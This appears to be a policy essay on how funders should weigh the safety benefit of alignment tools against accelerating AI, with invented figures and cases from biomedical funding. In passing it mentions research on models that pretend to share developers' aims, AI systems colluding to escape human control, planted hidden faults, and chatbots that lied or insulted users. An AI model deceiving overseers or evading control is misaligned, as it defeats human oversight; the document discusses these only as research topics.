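
In an example with invented figures, a company has $50 billion of revenue and spends $20 billion on computing each year.

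| Source of gain | Value if it happens | Chance | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tests | $400,000 | 100% | $400,000 |
| Fewer faults, raising revenue by 0.1% | $50 million | 10% | $5 million |
| A new design that cuts computing costs by 10% | $2 billion | 0.1% | $2 million |

The saving on tests is the smallest gain but the most certain. The value of the new design depends almost entirely on its chance of success, which nobody knows. With a 1% chance, it would be worth $20 million on average. With a 0.001% chance, it would be worth $20,000, which is less than the saving on tests.

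A tool can also move from one row to another. Many of Inspect's tests combine a task, a sandbox and an automatic score, which a developer also needs for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A company could in principle train its models on these tests, although the tests would then no longer measure those models fairly. The public collection is probably too small to matter much for training, but a funder who paid for thousands of new automatically scored tasks could be supplying training material as well as tests.

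## When use by AI developers serves a funder's aim and when it works against it

The Protein Data Bank could have led to new medicines even if the largest drug companies had ignored it, because smaller companies could have used it. Many alignment tools, by contrast, may reduce risk only if the developers of the strongest models use them. If only universities use a new method for catching deception, for example, the most powerful models will be as deceptive as before. Getting those developers to use a tool can therefore be the whole purpose of a grant.

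Suppose only three companies train models capable of serious harm. A free monitoring tool could prevent a great deal of harm if those three companies were its only users, but it would prevent very little if 500 university groups downloaded it and none of the three adopted it, even though the downloads would make it look popular.

Some tools work without AI developers' cooperation. A government can use an independent test to decide whether to allow a model's release, and software that repairs security holes protects people from hackers whichever AI the hackers use. But most alignment tools need developers' cooperation, so a funder has to weigh the safety they add against any acceleration of AI development.

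### Weighing safety against acceleration

A simple formula sets the two effects against each other:

N = S(1 − p) − hA(1 − q)

N is the grant's net benefit. S is the tool's safety benefit (in Winter's condition, S meant the inventor's share), and p is the share of that benefit that would have come anyway. A is the acceleration in weeks, h is the harm from each week of acceleration, and q is the share of the acceleration that would have happened anyway.

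S and h can use any unit, as long as it is the same for both. Here, one point is a 1-in-100,000 change in the chance of a catastrophe. The table compares two invented grants, with h set at 5 points per week.

| | Evaluation toolkit | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit (S) | 10 | 10 |
| Share that would have come anyway (p) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Acceleration in weeks (A) | 0.1 | 3 |
| Share that would have come anyway (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
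| Safety the grant adds, S(1 − p) | 7 | 3 |
| Harm the grant adds, hA(1 − q) | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| Net benefit (N) | 6.9 | −4.5 |

The toolkit resembles Inspect. It saves developers some engineering time, but they would have written most of the useful code themselves, so it hardly speeds them up. The training method makes models better at following instructions. Customers will pay for that, so developers would probably have found much of the safety benefit on their own. The method also helps them sell more powerful models.

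People disagree most about h. The next table shows how much it matters.

| Harm per week (h) | Added risk if powerful AI comes a year sooner | Toolkit | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 percentage points | 6.96 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.26 percentage points | 6.9 | −4.5 |
| 20 | 1 percentage point | 6.6 | −27 |

The training method breaks even at h = 2, so a funder who thinks that getting powerful AI a year sooner would add more than about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe should reject it. The toolkit is worth funding as long as h is below 350. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and thinks the added danger is small might give h a negative value, in which case acceleration counts in a grant's favour.

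Researchers sometimes defend a risky project by arguing that a company would have done it anyway, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because it usually discounts the safety benefit as well as the harm. If p and q are equal, the formula becomes (S − hA)(1 − p). The training method then scores (10 − 15)(1 − p), which is negative unless p is 1, in which case the grant changes nothing. Likewise, if companies would soon have invented RLHF, its inventors deserve less blame for the acceleration and less credit for the safety benefit.

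### How much a few weeks would take

Three weeks of acceleration would be a lot for one grant. In November 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of delaying the run by six weeks while other research continued. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only 2 to 3 days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this delay.

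Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland expects that continuing this practice throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. An acceleration of three weeks would therefore be about as large as the delay from a lasting change in how a leading company works.

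If the invented training method brought powerful AI forward by only two and a half days, its net benefit would be about +2.1 instead of −4.5. The method breaks even at 1.2 weeks, or about eight days. A funder therefore only needs to estimate A well enough to tell whether it is closer to two days or two weeks.

These comparisons come from one group's model of AI progress. A free method could matter more than a single delayed training run because every developer could use it, year after year. The estimates for the release of ChatGPT ranged from one to 16 weeks, but ChatGPT was a whole product, and few grants will pay for anything comparable.

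### Where the developer's profit comes in

The formula leaves out the developer's profit. If the toolkit saves a company $400,000, that alone makes nobody less safe. A funder might still dislike giving money to a rich company, but refusing a grant worth 6.9 points to avoid a $400,000 windfall would be a poor trade. The profit matters only if it speeds up AI development, replaces safety spending or gives one company too much power.

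A company could spend the savings on building more capable models. This hardly matters for small tools, since a company with a computing budget of $20 billion a year spends $400,000 in about ten minutes. It matters much more when a tool brings in revenue or investment, as RLHF did.

A grant can also replace money that AI developers would have spent on safety. Suppose a funder pays $5 million for a tool, and developers would otherwise have paid $3.5 million for a version that did 70% as much good. The grant adds only 30% of the tool's benefit, and the developers have $3.5 million to spend on something else. If they spend it on capabilities, the funder has in effect paid for $3.5 million of capabilities work.

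Cohen and Levinthal's results suggest that free knowledge can also attract private spending rather than replace it. A free test for deception might lead a company to hire people to run it and fix the faults it reveals. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for alignment tools, so a funder has to consider each project separately.

Concentrated power is harder to quantify. A tool that works only with the strongest models helps the few companies that have them, and could widen their lead over competitors. Profits from the tool also give them more money to lobby and buy rivals. A funder who worries about this could count it as a further drawback of grants that mainly help the market leader.

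Some of the profit might return to charity. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These donations could eventually give alignment research far more money than Anthropic has saved by using free tools. But a funder can't control when the founders give the money away or what they support.

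A positive N alone does not justify a grant, because the same money could do more good elsewhere. If the toolkit costs $2 million, it gives about 3.5 points per million dollars. A $10 million project worth 12 points has a higher N but gives only 1.2 points per million, so a funder with a limited budget should choose the toolkit.

### The argument from deployment

Some critics argue that safety work can raise risk even if it doesn't make AI more capable. For example, a company couldn't sell a cleaning robot that occasionally injured babies. If safety research fixes the obvious faults but leaves hidden ones, the company can start selling the robot, and the hidden faults then cause harm in millions of homes.

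The argument depends on the company's interests differing from everyone else's. In a hypothetical case, a company expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model but would lose $100 billion, its entire value, if the model caused a disaster. It can expect to profit from the release if the chance of disaster is below 10%. The release would be worth $100 billion to society, but a disaster would cost society $10 trillion, so society can expect to benefit only if the chance is below 1%.

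| Chance of disaster before and after safety work | What the company does | Effect of the safety work on society |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 12% | Holds the model back either way | None |
| 12% to 8% | Releases it because of the safety work | Loses $700 billion |
| 8% to 6% | Releases it either way | Gains $200 billion |
| 12% to 0.5% | Releases it because of the safety work | Gains $50 billion |

In the second row, researchers made the model a third less dangerous, but society ended up much worse off, so S in the formula was negative. This result depends on the company holding back a model it considers too dangerous. If the company would have released the model anyway, as in the third row, any reduction in risk is a gain.

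Companies have often released models with known faults. Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot online after it insulted users, and xAI released Grok 4 although it often lied on the MASK honesty test. These cases look more like the third row than the second. But the faults were unlikely to kill anyone, and a company might be more careful with a model that could cause deaths.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the critics. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company delayed training because it needed to improve security and alignment. If outside researchers had already solved those problems, the company might have started on time. But by Lifland's estimate, that would have brought dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days, which seems a small drawback compared with real improvements in security and alignment.

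Partial progress is useful if failures become gradually less harmful as researchers learn more. The critics' case is strongest if a model can seem safe until it reaches some level of ability and then suddenly become dangerous, because fixing today's faults would then make people more confident without removing the main danger. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for future models, which is a reason to favour tools that look for hidden faults over tools that only remove visible ones.

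A test can make a company more cautious by finding a fault its staff had missed, but it can also falsely reassure them if it misses the fault. Funders can reduce that danger by paying people to try to fool the tests.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) responds to the worry about false confidence. It says that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, and some had no safety research team, but that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. That was a fair answer in 2022, but it is less reassuring now that leading developers have safety teams and publish their test results.

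Another objection is that only cautious companies will adopt safety measures that take time or computing power, and that they will then fall behind reckless rivals, who will build the most powerful models. Amodei hopes instead that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, partly because job applicants who prefer responsible employers put pressure on them to do so. He has an obvious interest in this account, but he also concedes that for Anthropic, being ahead "accelerates the field".

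Whether use by AI developers serves a funder's aim depends on the tool. Every company has a reason to adopt methods that improve its product, but those methods are also the most likely to speed up AI development. Costly safeguards are less likely to do so, but reckless companies may ignore them. Funders can avoid this dilemma with grants that make safeguards cheaper to run. These grants give companies less reason to ignore safeguards and don't make the models more capable.

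### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The idea of favouring safety work over capabilities work is older than today's chatbots. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, describe it as changing the relative timing of inventions to reduce a particular risk. Society may want to delay technologies that increase the risk and bring forward three kinds that reduce it:

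- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Most alignment tools belong here.
- Defensive technologies protect people without changing the source of danger. An AI that finds and repairs security holes in hospital software is an example.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

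Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on that paper, why the order of inventions can matter even if people will eventually invent everything. For example, vaccines could have come before long-distance sea voyages, and they could then have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Sandberg also reviews attempts to stop dangerous technologies. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. AI has some features of both kinds of technology. Training the strongest models takes enormous data centres, but many companies and governments want those models, and anyone can copy a published method. A charity can't ban anything, so it can influence the order mainly by bringing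 safety work forward.

Timing is therefore an important part of p. Suppose dangerous models will arrive in three years, and a grant would produce a monitoring tool in two. If developers would otherwise take five years to build the tool, the grant provides protection during the first two years of danger. If they would otherwise take two and a half, the grant only makes the tool available six months earlier, when there is nothing dangerous to monitor, and p is close to 1.

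Early tools can still be worth having if they influence how companies design their systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. But that estimate draws on several older technologies, and AI companies may get more chances to correct an early mistake because they replace their models so often.

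Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they found that both are sometimes possible. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called the approach a principle of responsible innovation, while the 2023 revision calls it one way to find options that then need wider consideration. The more modest claim seems right, because in 2017 it would have been hard to predict that a method for teaching a simulated robot to do backflips would help to launch ChatGPT.

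### A test for side effects on capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a way to check for acceleration before it happens. Researchers measure how much a method improves safety, then whether it also improves general abilities, such as a program's scores in Atari games or its accuracy on ImageNet. A method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability, and the most cautious researchers should look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

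Their example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. A self-driving car might use it to slow down when it encounters something unfamiliar. More accurate image-recognition models are usually better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a more accurate one. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate, and these pass the test.

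They think training on human preferences does worse because people prefer smarter models, so rewarding those preferences can make a model more capable. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two because accuracy is a general ability.

The recommended ratio is useful, but a funder also has to decide how high it should be. In the formula, a grant is worthwhile if it adds more than h points of safety per week of acceleration. The invented toolkit adds 7 points of safety and 0.02 weeks of acceleration, or 350 points per week. The training method adds 3 points and 1.5 weeks, or 2 points per week. Both might improve a model's balance between safety and capability, but at h = 5 only the toolkit is worth funding.

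A method can also accelerate AI development by increasing sales, which benchmark scores can miss. RLHF at first lowered some of GPT-3's scores, so it might have passed a test based on them, yet it still helped make a very popular product. A better test would also cover whether a method makes models cheaper to train or easier to sell.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain safety problems. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models. This answer is even more convincing now than it was in 2022, because so many companies are racing to build those models.

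### What Coefficient Giving asks

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. With that much outside money available, a developer could reasonably expect someone else to pay for research it needs.

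In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* marks eight as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human control and experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It sets a high standard for proposals in three others, including new, more transparent model designs. Applicants might have to explain how their work addresses the dangers from either AI agents of nearly human ability or systems far beyond it.

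These questions are mostly about S. The call's main page has no explicit test for acceleration or for what developers would pay for themselves, although a separate page has more detailed criteria for each area. Most of the favourites would still do well on both tests. For example, planting a hidden fault in a model to see whether safety training removes it is unlikely to help a company sell anything.

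Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start new AI safety organisations, comes closer to asking about p. It seeks founders pursuing social good that "markets won't provide on their own". Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the project add that founders must aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk and explain how their work would do this. For-profit companies can apply, but Coefficient Giving does not expect to fund them unless they are public-benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose. It also warns that revenue may not track the impact founders care about. These conditions are sensible, but a nonprofit that gives away the wrong tool can speed up AI as easily as a company can.

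Coefficient Giving has some reason to think that p is low for many projects. The post *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* suggests that most activities that would improve the outcome of powerful AI have no significant project behind them, and it lists security software for AI developers as one of the gaps. But developers don't always announce what they are building for themselves, and they have their own reasons to prevent theft of their models. A funder should ask developers about their plans before concluding that none of them is working on a gap privately.

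Developers pay for some outside safety research. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, August 2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, one of the company's products. The topics include how to make an AI better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them. Such grants are welcome, but credits don't pay salaries, and they are most useful for research that suits Tinker.

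### What to fund and what to leave to developers

The table applies these considerations to the main types of alignment infrastructure. The judgements are rough, and a particular project could be an exception.

| Type | Would developers pay for it? | Likely acceleration | Best choice for a funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for deception or sabotage | Only partly, since bad results could embarrass them | Small | Fund |
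| Attempts to defeat safeguards and tests | Partly | Small | Fund |
| Tools for finding faults inside models | Partly | Usually small, with a slight chance of a large effect | Fund, but check findings that could make models more efficient |
| Large collections of automatically scored tasks | Yes, if they resemble work that customers pay for | Possibly large | Fund only tasks that reveal a specific danger |
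| Training that makes models more helpful | Yes | Possibly large | Leave to developers |
| Repairs to one company's product | Yes | Varies | Leave to developers |

A small chance of a large acceleration need not rule out a grant. If interpretability research has a 1% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by ten weeks, the expected acceleration is 0.1 weeks, the same as for the hypothetical toolkit. At h = 5, that would subtract at most half a point, so a project with a substantial safety benefit would still be worthwhile.

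The case for having developers fund work themselves is clearest when the work earns back its cost. A company doesn't need a charity's help with a $5 million repair that brings in $50 million of extra sales. It usually doesn't need help fixing a fault that affects only its own chatbot either, because it gets most of the benefit.

Fairness supports the same conclusion, because developers create much of the risk and have the most power to reduce it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility for safety widely must not make the leading developers less accountable. If funders always step in, companies may learn to wait for them.

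A funder may still have reason to pay for a tool that a company would build itself, because the company may keep it private. If three developers each account for a third of the risk, and only one would build the tool for itself, p is only about a third, and a public version could still be worth funding. Funders can also pay to keep testing independent, because a testing organisation that relies on a developer's money may hesitate to publish a damaging result, even if the developer never asks it to hold back.

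New laws could change which grants make sense. Amodei proposes that government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the most advanced models, and that the government be able to block a dangerous release. If such a law passed, developers would need their models tested to stay in business, so funders could leave them to pay for more of the routine testing. Research into better tests would become more valuable, because if a test missed a fault, the government could approve a dangerous model for release.

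## Which terms of release bring value back to the public

Funders can release a resource freely or ask for something in return. Governments and charities have tried price limits, licences, levies and shareholdings on earlier resources, with very uneven results.

Money recovered from a company makes nobody safer until someone spends it on safety. In the earlier invented example, an evaluation toolkit cost $2 million and had a net benefit of 6.9 points. Suppose three developers each account for a third of that benefit, and a fee leads one of them to do without the toolkit. The toolkit then loses 2.3 points. If the funder's other projects are as cost-effective as the toolkit, buying those points back would cost about $670,000, or a third of what the toolkit cost. The same reasoning gives a general rule:

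revenue needed = share of benefit lost × cost of the tool

If the other projects are only half as cost-effective, the funder needs twice as much. The two remaining developers would pay at most what the toolkit saves them. If 50 ready-made tests save each developer $400,000, as assumed earlier, the fee would raise at most $800,000 before the cost of negotiating and collecting it, and would barely be worth charging.

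### Price conditions

In 1989 the NIH adopted a "reasonable pricing" clause for exclusive licences to its patents and for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a company works with a government laboratory. Love (2024), in *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal*, traces the clause to anger over the price of AZT, an HIV drug developed with considerable NIH support. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for affordable medicines.

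Under the clause's standard wording, the NIH could ask a company for confidential evidence of a reasonable relationship between a drug's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. But the government could not set the price. Bristol-Myers Squibb brought two drugs to market under versions of the clause in the early 1990s.

The government could license rival manufacturers of the HIV drug ddI if the company selling it failed to justify its price. The company priced ddI considerably below AZT, the only comparable drug. The NIH could also end the company's exclusive rights after ten years, and did so in 2001.

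The clause for the cancer drug Taxol was weaker, because the company promised only to take the NIH's concerns into account. The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, sent the company a list of 15 other cancer drugs and asked it to charge no more than their median price. The company set its price just below the median, at $4.87 a milligram, for a drug the government had been making for $0.25 a milligram. Taxpayers had paid for most of the research, but the comparison with other drugs did not take that into account.

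The NIH dropped the clause in 1995. Its director, Harold Varmus, said in the announcement that the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations". Opponents of price conditions still cite the increase in CRADAs that followed, from an average of 32 a year to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997.

Most of that jump came from a change in what the NIH counted. In 1996 it introduced "materials" CRADAs, which resemble the simple contracts laboratories use to exchange research materials. Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, separates the two types and finds 32 standard agreements in both 1995 and 1997. But 1997 was a low year, so averages over six years give a fairer comparison.

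| Yearly average | 1990–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agreements | 32 | 41 |
| Materials agreements | None | 83 |
| Standard agreements per $1 billion of NIH budget | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Standard agreements rose by 28% but fell relative to the NIH's fast-growing budget. That comparison is imperfect, because most of the budget goes to outside researchers, while CRADAs involve the government's own laboratories. Removing the clause may have brought back a few partners, but these figures don't show a large recovery.

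The clause may also have discouraged some agreements when it began. The number of standard agreements had roughly doubled each year from 1987 to 1989, reaching 42, and then fell to 32. However, Congress had created this kind of agreement only in 1986, so some of the early growth probably came from companies trying something new.

Bristol-Myers sold cisplatin, a cancer drug invented with an NIH grant, under an exclusive licence from a patent company called Research Corporation. In 1982 Research Corporation asked the government to extend the licence. The government granted five more years in 1983, on condition that Bristol-Myers cut the price by 30% and gave $35 million to independent research. This was not clearly a good deal for patients, because five other manufacturers wanted to sell the drug and had also offered to pay for research, and competition might have cut the price further.

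The NIH has since imposed a condition again, though a milder one. Since October 2025, companies applying for certain commercial licences have had to explain how they will promote patients' access to the resulting product (NIH, 2025).

Price conditions don't suit alignment tools well, because making powerful AI cheaper would speed up its use without making it safer. A condition on conduct, such as a duty to publish test results, would be more useful. But the NIH could bargain for conditions because it had exclusive rights that companies wanted, and a funder who gives a tool to everyone has nothing to withhold from a company that refuses.

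The funder could restrict access to one part of the infrastructure. For example, a testing organisation could publish its software but keep some test questions secret, and run the secret questions only for developers who agree to publish their scores. A developer could refuse, so this works best when customers or regulators expect to see a score.

### Licences against enclosure

Under another kind of condition, users pay nothing but may not restrict others' access to what they received. The HapMap project, a $130 million international effort that began in 2002, mapped common patterns of genetic variation in 270 people. Its organisers worried that a company might combine the free data with its own, patent the result and then block other researchers.

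The project therefore made users click to accept a free licence before they could see individual people's genetic data. Users promised not to prevent others from using the data, and to share it only with people who had made the same promise. The second promise kept the HapMap data out of public databases such as Ensembl, a widely used genome website, because those databases let anyone download their contents.

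The project dropped the licence in December 2004, as NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) explains. By then, its researchers had released data on about one million SNPs, and the company Perlegen Sciences on about 1.6 million more. New methods had also made it easy to work out the patterns from the raw data. The project's organisers concluded that the patterns were now too obvious to patent, so publication protected the data without a licence.

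Software developers use a similar device called copyleft. Anyone who distributes a changed version of a copyleft program has to release the changes on the same terms. But under most copyleft licences, an AI company that improves a testing tool for its own use doesn't have to release the improvements, because it isn't distributing them. Stricter licences also apply when the public uses a changed program over the internet, but they still exempt internal use, and some companies forbid their staff to use software released under them.

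A licence on code or data also leaves others free to use the underlying ideas, as ImageNet's non-commercial terms did. Copyleft could suit a tool that start-ups might turn into a closed product. But if a tool is mainly meant to get developers to test their models, copyleft risks putting off the most important users for little in return.

### Early access for companies that pay

UK Biobank, a health study, holds samples and medical records from about 500,000 volunteers. Sequencing every volunteer's whole genome cost £200 million. The British government and the Wellcome Trust paid half, and four drug companies, Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson, paid the rest. In return, the companies could use the data nine months before other approved researchers.

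Celera's restrictions also lasted only a short time, and Williams found that they reduced research on the affected genes for years afterwards. But the public project was going to sequence those genes by 2003 anyway, whereas UK Biobank might have had to wait for public money. If it would have needed two more years to raise the other £100 million, giving the companies early access got the data to other researchers 15 months sooner. If public money was available immediately, early access delayed those researchers by nine months.

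Such a delay would be harder to accept for a tool that detects deception. While one paying developer had the tool to itself, its rivals could release several models without it. The developer would also gain a lead, which might encourage its rivals to hurry. A few weeks' private notice is easier to defend when a researcher finds a dangerous fault in a developer's model, because the developer can repair the fault before anyone learns how to exploit it.

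OpenFold gives its members, including drug companies, early access to models that everyone can later use, so this form of membership takes nothing away from the public. Understanding AI reports that one member, Apheris, is also building a version of OpenFold3 from drug companies' private protein structures. Only companies that supply structures will be able to use that version.

Apheris plans to use federated training, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model, so no company has to show its structures to a competitor. The rule against free-riding gives each company a reason to take part, but the public benefits only if the improved model leads to better drugs.

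AI developers could likewise pool records of how their models misbehave, but the developer with the most records would have the least reason to join. If one developer has 1,000 records and two rivals have 200 each, the first gains 400 by joining, while each rival gains 1,200. And if only members can use the pool, a careless developer that stays out will release a worse-tested model. A funder could pay for the pool on condition that members publish the general types of fault they find, leaving out details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

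### Levies and paid services

The Cali Fund, set up under a UN agreement and operating since February 2025, asks drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies that use genetic data from nature to contribute 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with $10 billion of profit on $50 billion of revenue would pay $100 million by the first measure or $50 million by the second. The fund's designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year.

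By October 2026 the UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists the contributors as Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000). Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571 between them.

Payment is voluntary and no country has passed a law to encourage it, so a company that pays is at a disadvantage against competitors that do not. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether a certificate of payment will protect them from having to pay again under national law. The drug industry's international federation argues that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to discover medicines.

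According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the fund was still nearly empty when countries discussed it again at a UN conference in Armenia that ended in October 2026. The conference president's draft decision, in CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the suggested rates and proposes temporary certificates to attract contributors. It would also let the fund make early payments once it holds $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

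Drug companies have given far more to OpenFold than to the Cali Fund. OpenFold offers them a model they need and some control over it, while a contributor to the Cali Fund gets little that its competitors don't also get. A voluntary levy on alignment tools would probably fail for the same reason.

Under a compulsory levy of 0.1% of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have owed about $105 million a year at their August 2026 rate of sales. A levy on profit would raise less from a company that spends most of its income on computing.

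A government would do better to charge every large developer than to charge only those that use free tools. Outsiders cannot easily tell which tools a company uses, and a charge for use would give companies a reason to avoid the tools. A developer cannot lower a general levy by testing less. However, only a government could impose such a levy, and companies might move some of their business to escape it.

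The Wikimedia Foundation, which owns Wikipedia, charges large companies without a levy. Anyone can still copy Wikipedia for free, but the foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells a faster, more reliable feed of its articles, with technical support. Google was an early customer, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined by January 2026. In its early years the service earned a few million dollars a year, a small part of the foundation's income.

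This model suits testing software well. The maintainers of the public collection of tests built for Inspect needed $50,000 from donors in 2025 to keep fixing bugs. One developer paying $100,000 a year for guaranteed repairs would have covered that twice over, while universities continued to use the tests for free. But maintainers might repair the tests their customers care about and neglect the rest. A funder could guard against this by paying separately for the upkeep of tests that developers have little interest in running.

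### Public shares and contributions from developers

A government can also share in a company's profits by owning part of the company. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund was one of the investors in Isomorphic's $2.1 billion funding round in May 2026, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). The announcement doesn't state how much the fund invested or how large its stake is.

The fund bought its shares as any investor would, rather than receiving them in return for public science. If it pays $20 million for shares and later sells them for $60 million, taxpayers gain $40 million, as they would from any other shares that tripled in value. The purchase brings back some of the value created from the Protein Data Bank only if the shares turn out to be worth more than the fund paid. If Isomorphic's drugs fail, taxpayers could lose their investment as well as getting no medicines.

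To get a return on the public's earlier spending, a government would have to receive shares below their market price. It could ask for discounted shares in exchange for something a company cannot get elsewhere, such as access to confidential health records, but not for the protein archive, which is already free.

Shares in a capability developer would have an extra drawback. Buying new shares gives the company money for more computing. A government that owns shares also gains when AI development speeds up, which could make it more reluctant to regulate. The best argument for owning them is that the public would receive some of the profits if AI companies came to take a much larger part of the economy. That would help people whose jobs AI had replaced, but would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

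Developers can instead help pay for the research directly. AISI's Alignment Project makes grants to outside researchers, and its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, governments and charities. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) in February 2026, helping bring the total to £27 million. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI's October revenue would raise nearly seven times OpenAI's contribution every year.

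This kind of contribution doesn't drive users away, because the results are free. But it may add less than it appears to if the company would otherwise have spent the money on its own safety research. Funders should also be careful about matching developers' contributions to particular projects. Developers will favor research that improves their products, so matching would draw public money towards work they might have paid for alone. Developers should instead contribute to a common pool and let someone else choose the projects.

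### Keeping some findings private

A funder who worries about speeding up AI development may care more about who can see a result than about who pays. Most of the debate over who should see results concerns interpretability research, because understanding how a model works could help people build a stronger one.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, proposed deciding case by case how widely to share each finding. Researchers would publish a finding widely if it seemed unlikely to advance capabilities. They would first show a riskier one to a few trusted people and organisations, then decide whether to share it more widely. There are many levels of release, from a private document to a blog post, a conference paper and a publicity campaign.

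Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that interpretability had so far contributed little to capabilities, which had advanced mostly through broad insights and trial and error. But they suspected this was because the field was still weak. A method good enough to reveal a model's plans might also reveal how to improve the model. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the harm, so a researcher who has safely published minor results has learned little about whether a major one is safe to publish.

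The main objection to secrecy is that it would slow safety research more than capability research. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on building stronger models, so each shared result matters more to interpretability researchers. Capability researchers have many other sources of ideas. Secrecy would also shut out students and independent researchers, who have no trusted group to join, and discourage academics, who need publications.

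How much secrecy harms a field depends partly on the kind of progress the field needs. A small group might find one great insight in private, but reliable software for looking inside models needs thousands of users to try it, report faults and improve it. One defender of openness would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in return, everyone could easily examine their own models.

Those who favour more secrecy answer that capabilities are easier to improve than to understand, and that far more people and money are available to exploit a useful idea. Some want a network of groups that share freely with one another and promise not to use the results to build stronger models. Others think that if a project is too dangerous to publish, researchers should usually work on something else.

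The formula from the previous section can put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose a finding is worth 10 points of safety if its discoverers publish it and 4 if they share it with only five trusted groups. Publishing it also brings powerful AI forward by A weeks, at a cost of 5 points a week. Publication is better if

10 − 5A > 4

which means that A is less than 1.2 weeks, or about eight days. If each week does 20 points of harm, the limit falls to about two days. Few findings are likely to speed up AI by eight days, given that delaying a leading company's training run by six weeks may cost it only two or three. Two days is easier to imagine, so people who think acceleration is very dangerous have reason to restrict more findings.

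A leak to a single developer would be worse than a leak to everyone, which would bring the safety benefit along with the acceleration. That developer could use the finding to build stronger models while most safety researchers knew nothing about it.

A more basic difficulty is that the trusted group has to include the developers of the strongest models, because many safety methods work only if those developers use them. These companies are also the best able to turn a finding into a more capable model. They could sign a promise to use it only for safety, but outsiders would struggle to check whether they had kept it. Restricted release is therefore most useful for findings that outside researchers can develop further on their own before any developer needs them.

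### Comparing the terms

The table shows what happened in these cases, with a rough judgement of how each arrangement would affect acceleration if a funder applied it to alignment tools.

| Terms | Money raised | Users lost | Cost of enforcement | Effect on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price conditions | None directly, apart from $35 million for research on cisplatin | Perhaps a few partners | High | Slight increase if AI becomes cheaper |
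| Licence against enclosure | None | Public databases, in HapMap's case | High for internal use | Little |
| Timed exclusivity | £100 million for UK Biobank | Everyone else, for nine months | Low | Possible increase from a race to catch up |
| Membership | About $17 million of computing for OpenFold | None from the public model | Low | Small, unless members pool useful training data |
| Voluntary levy | $7,085 for the Cali Fund | Few | Low | None |
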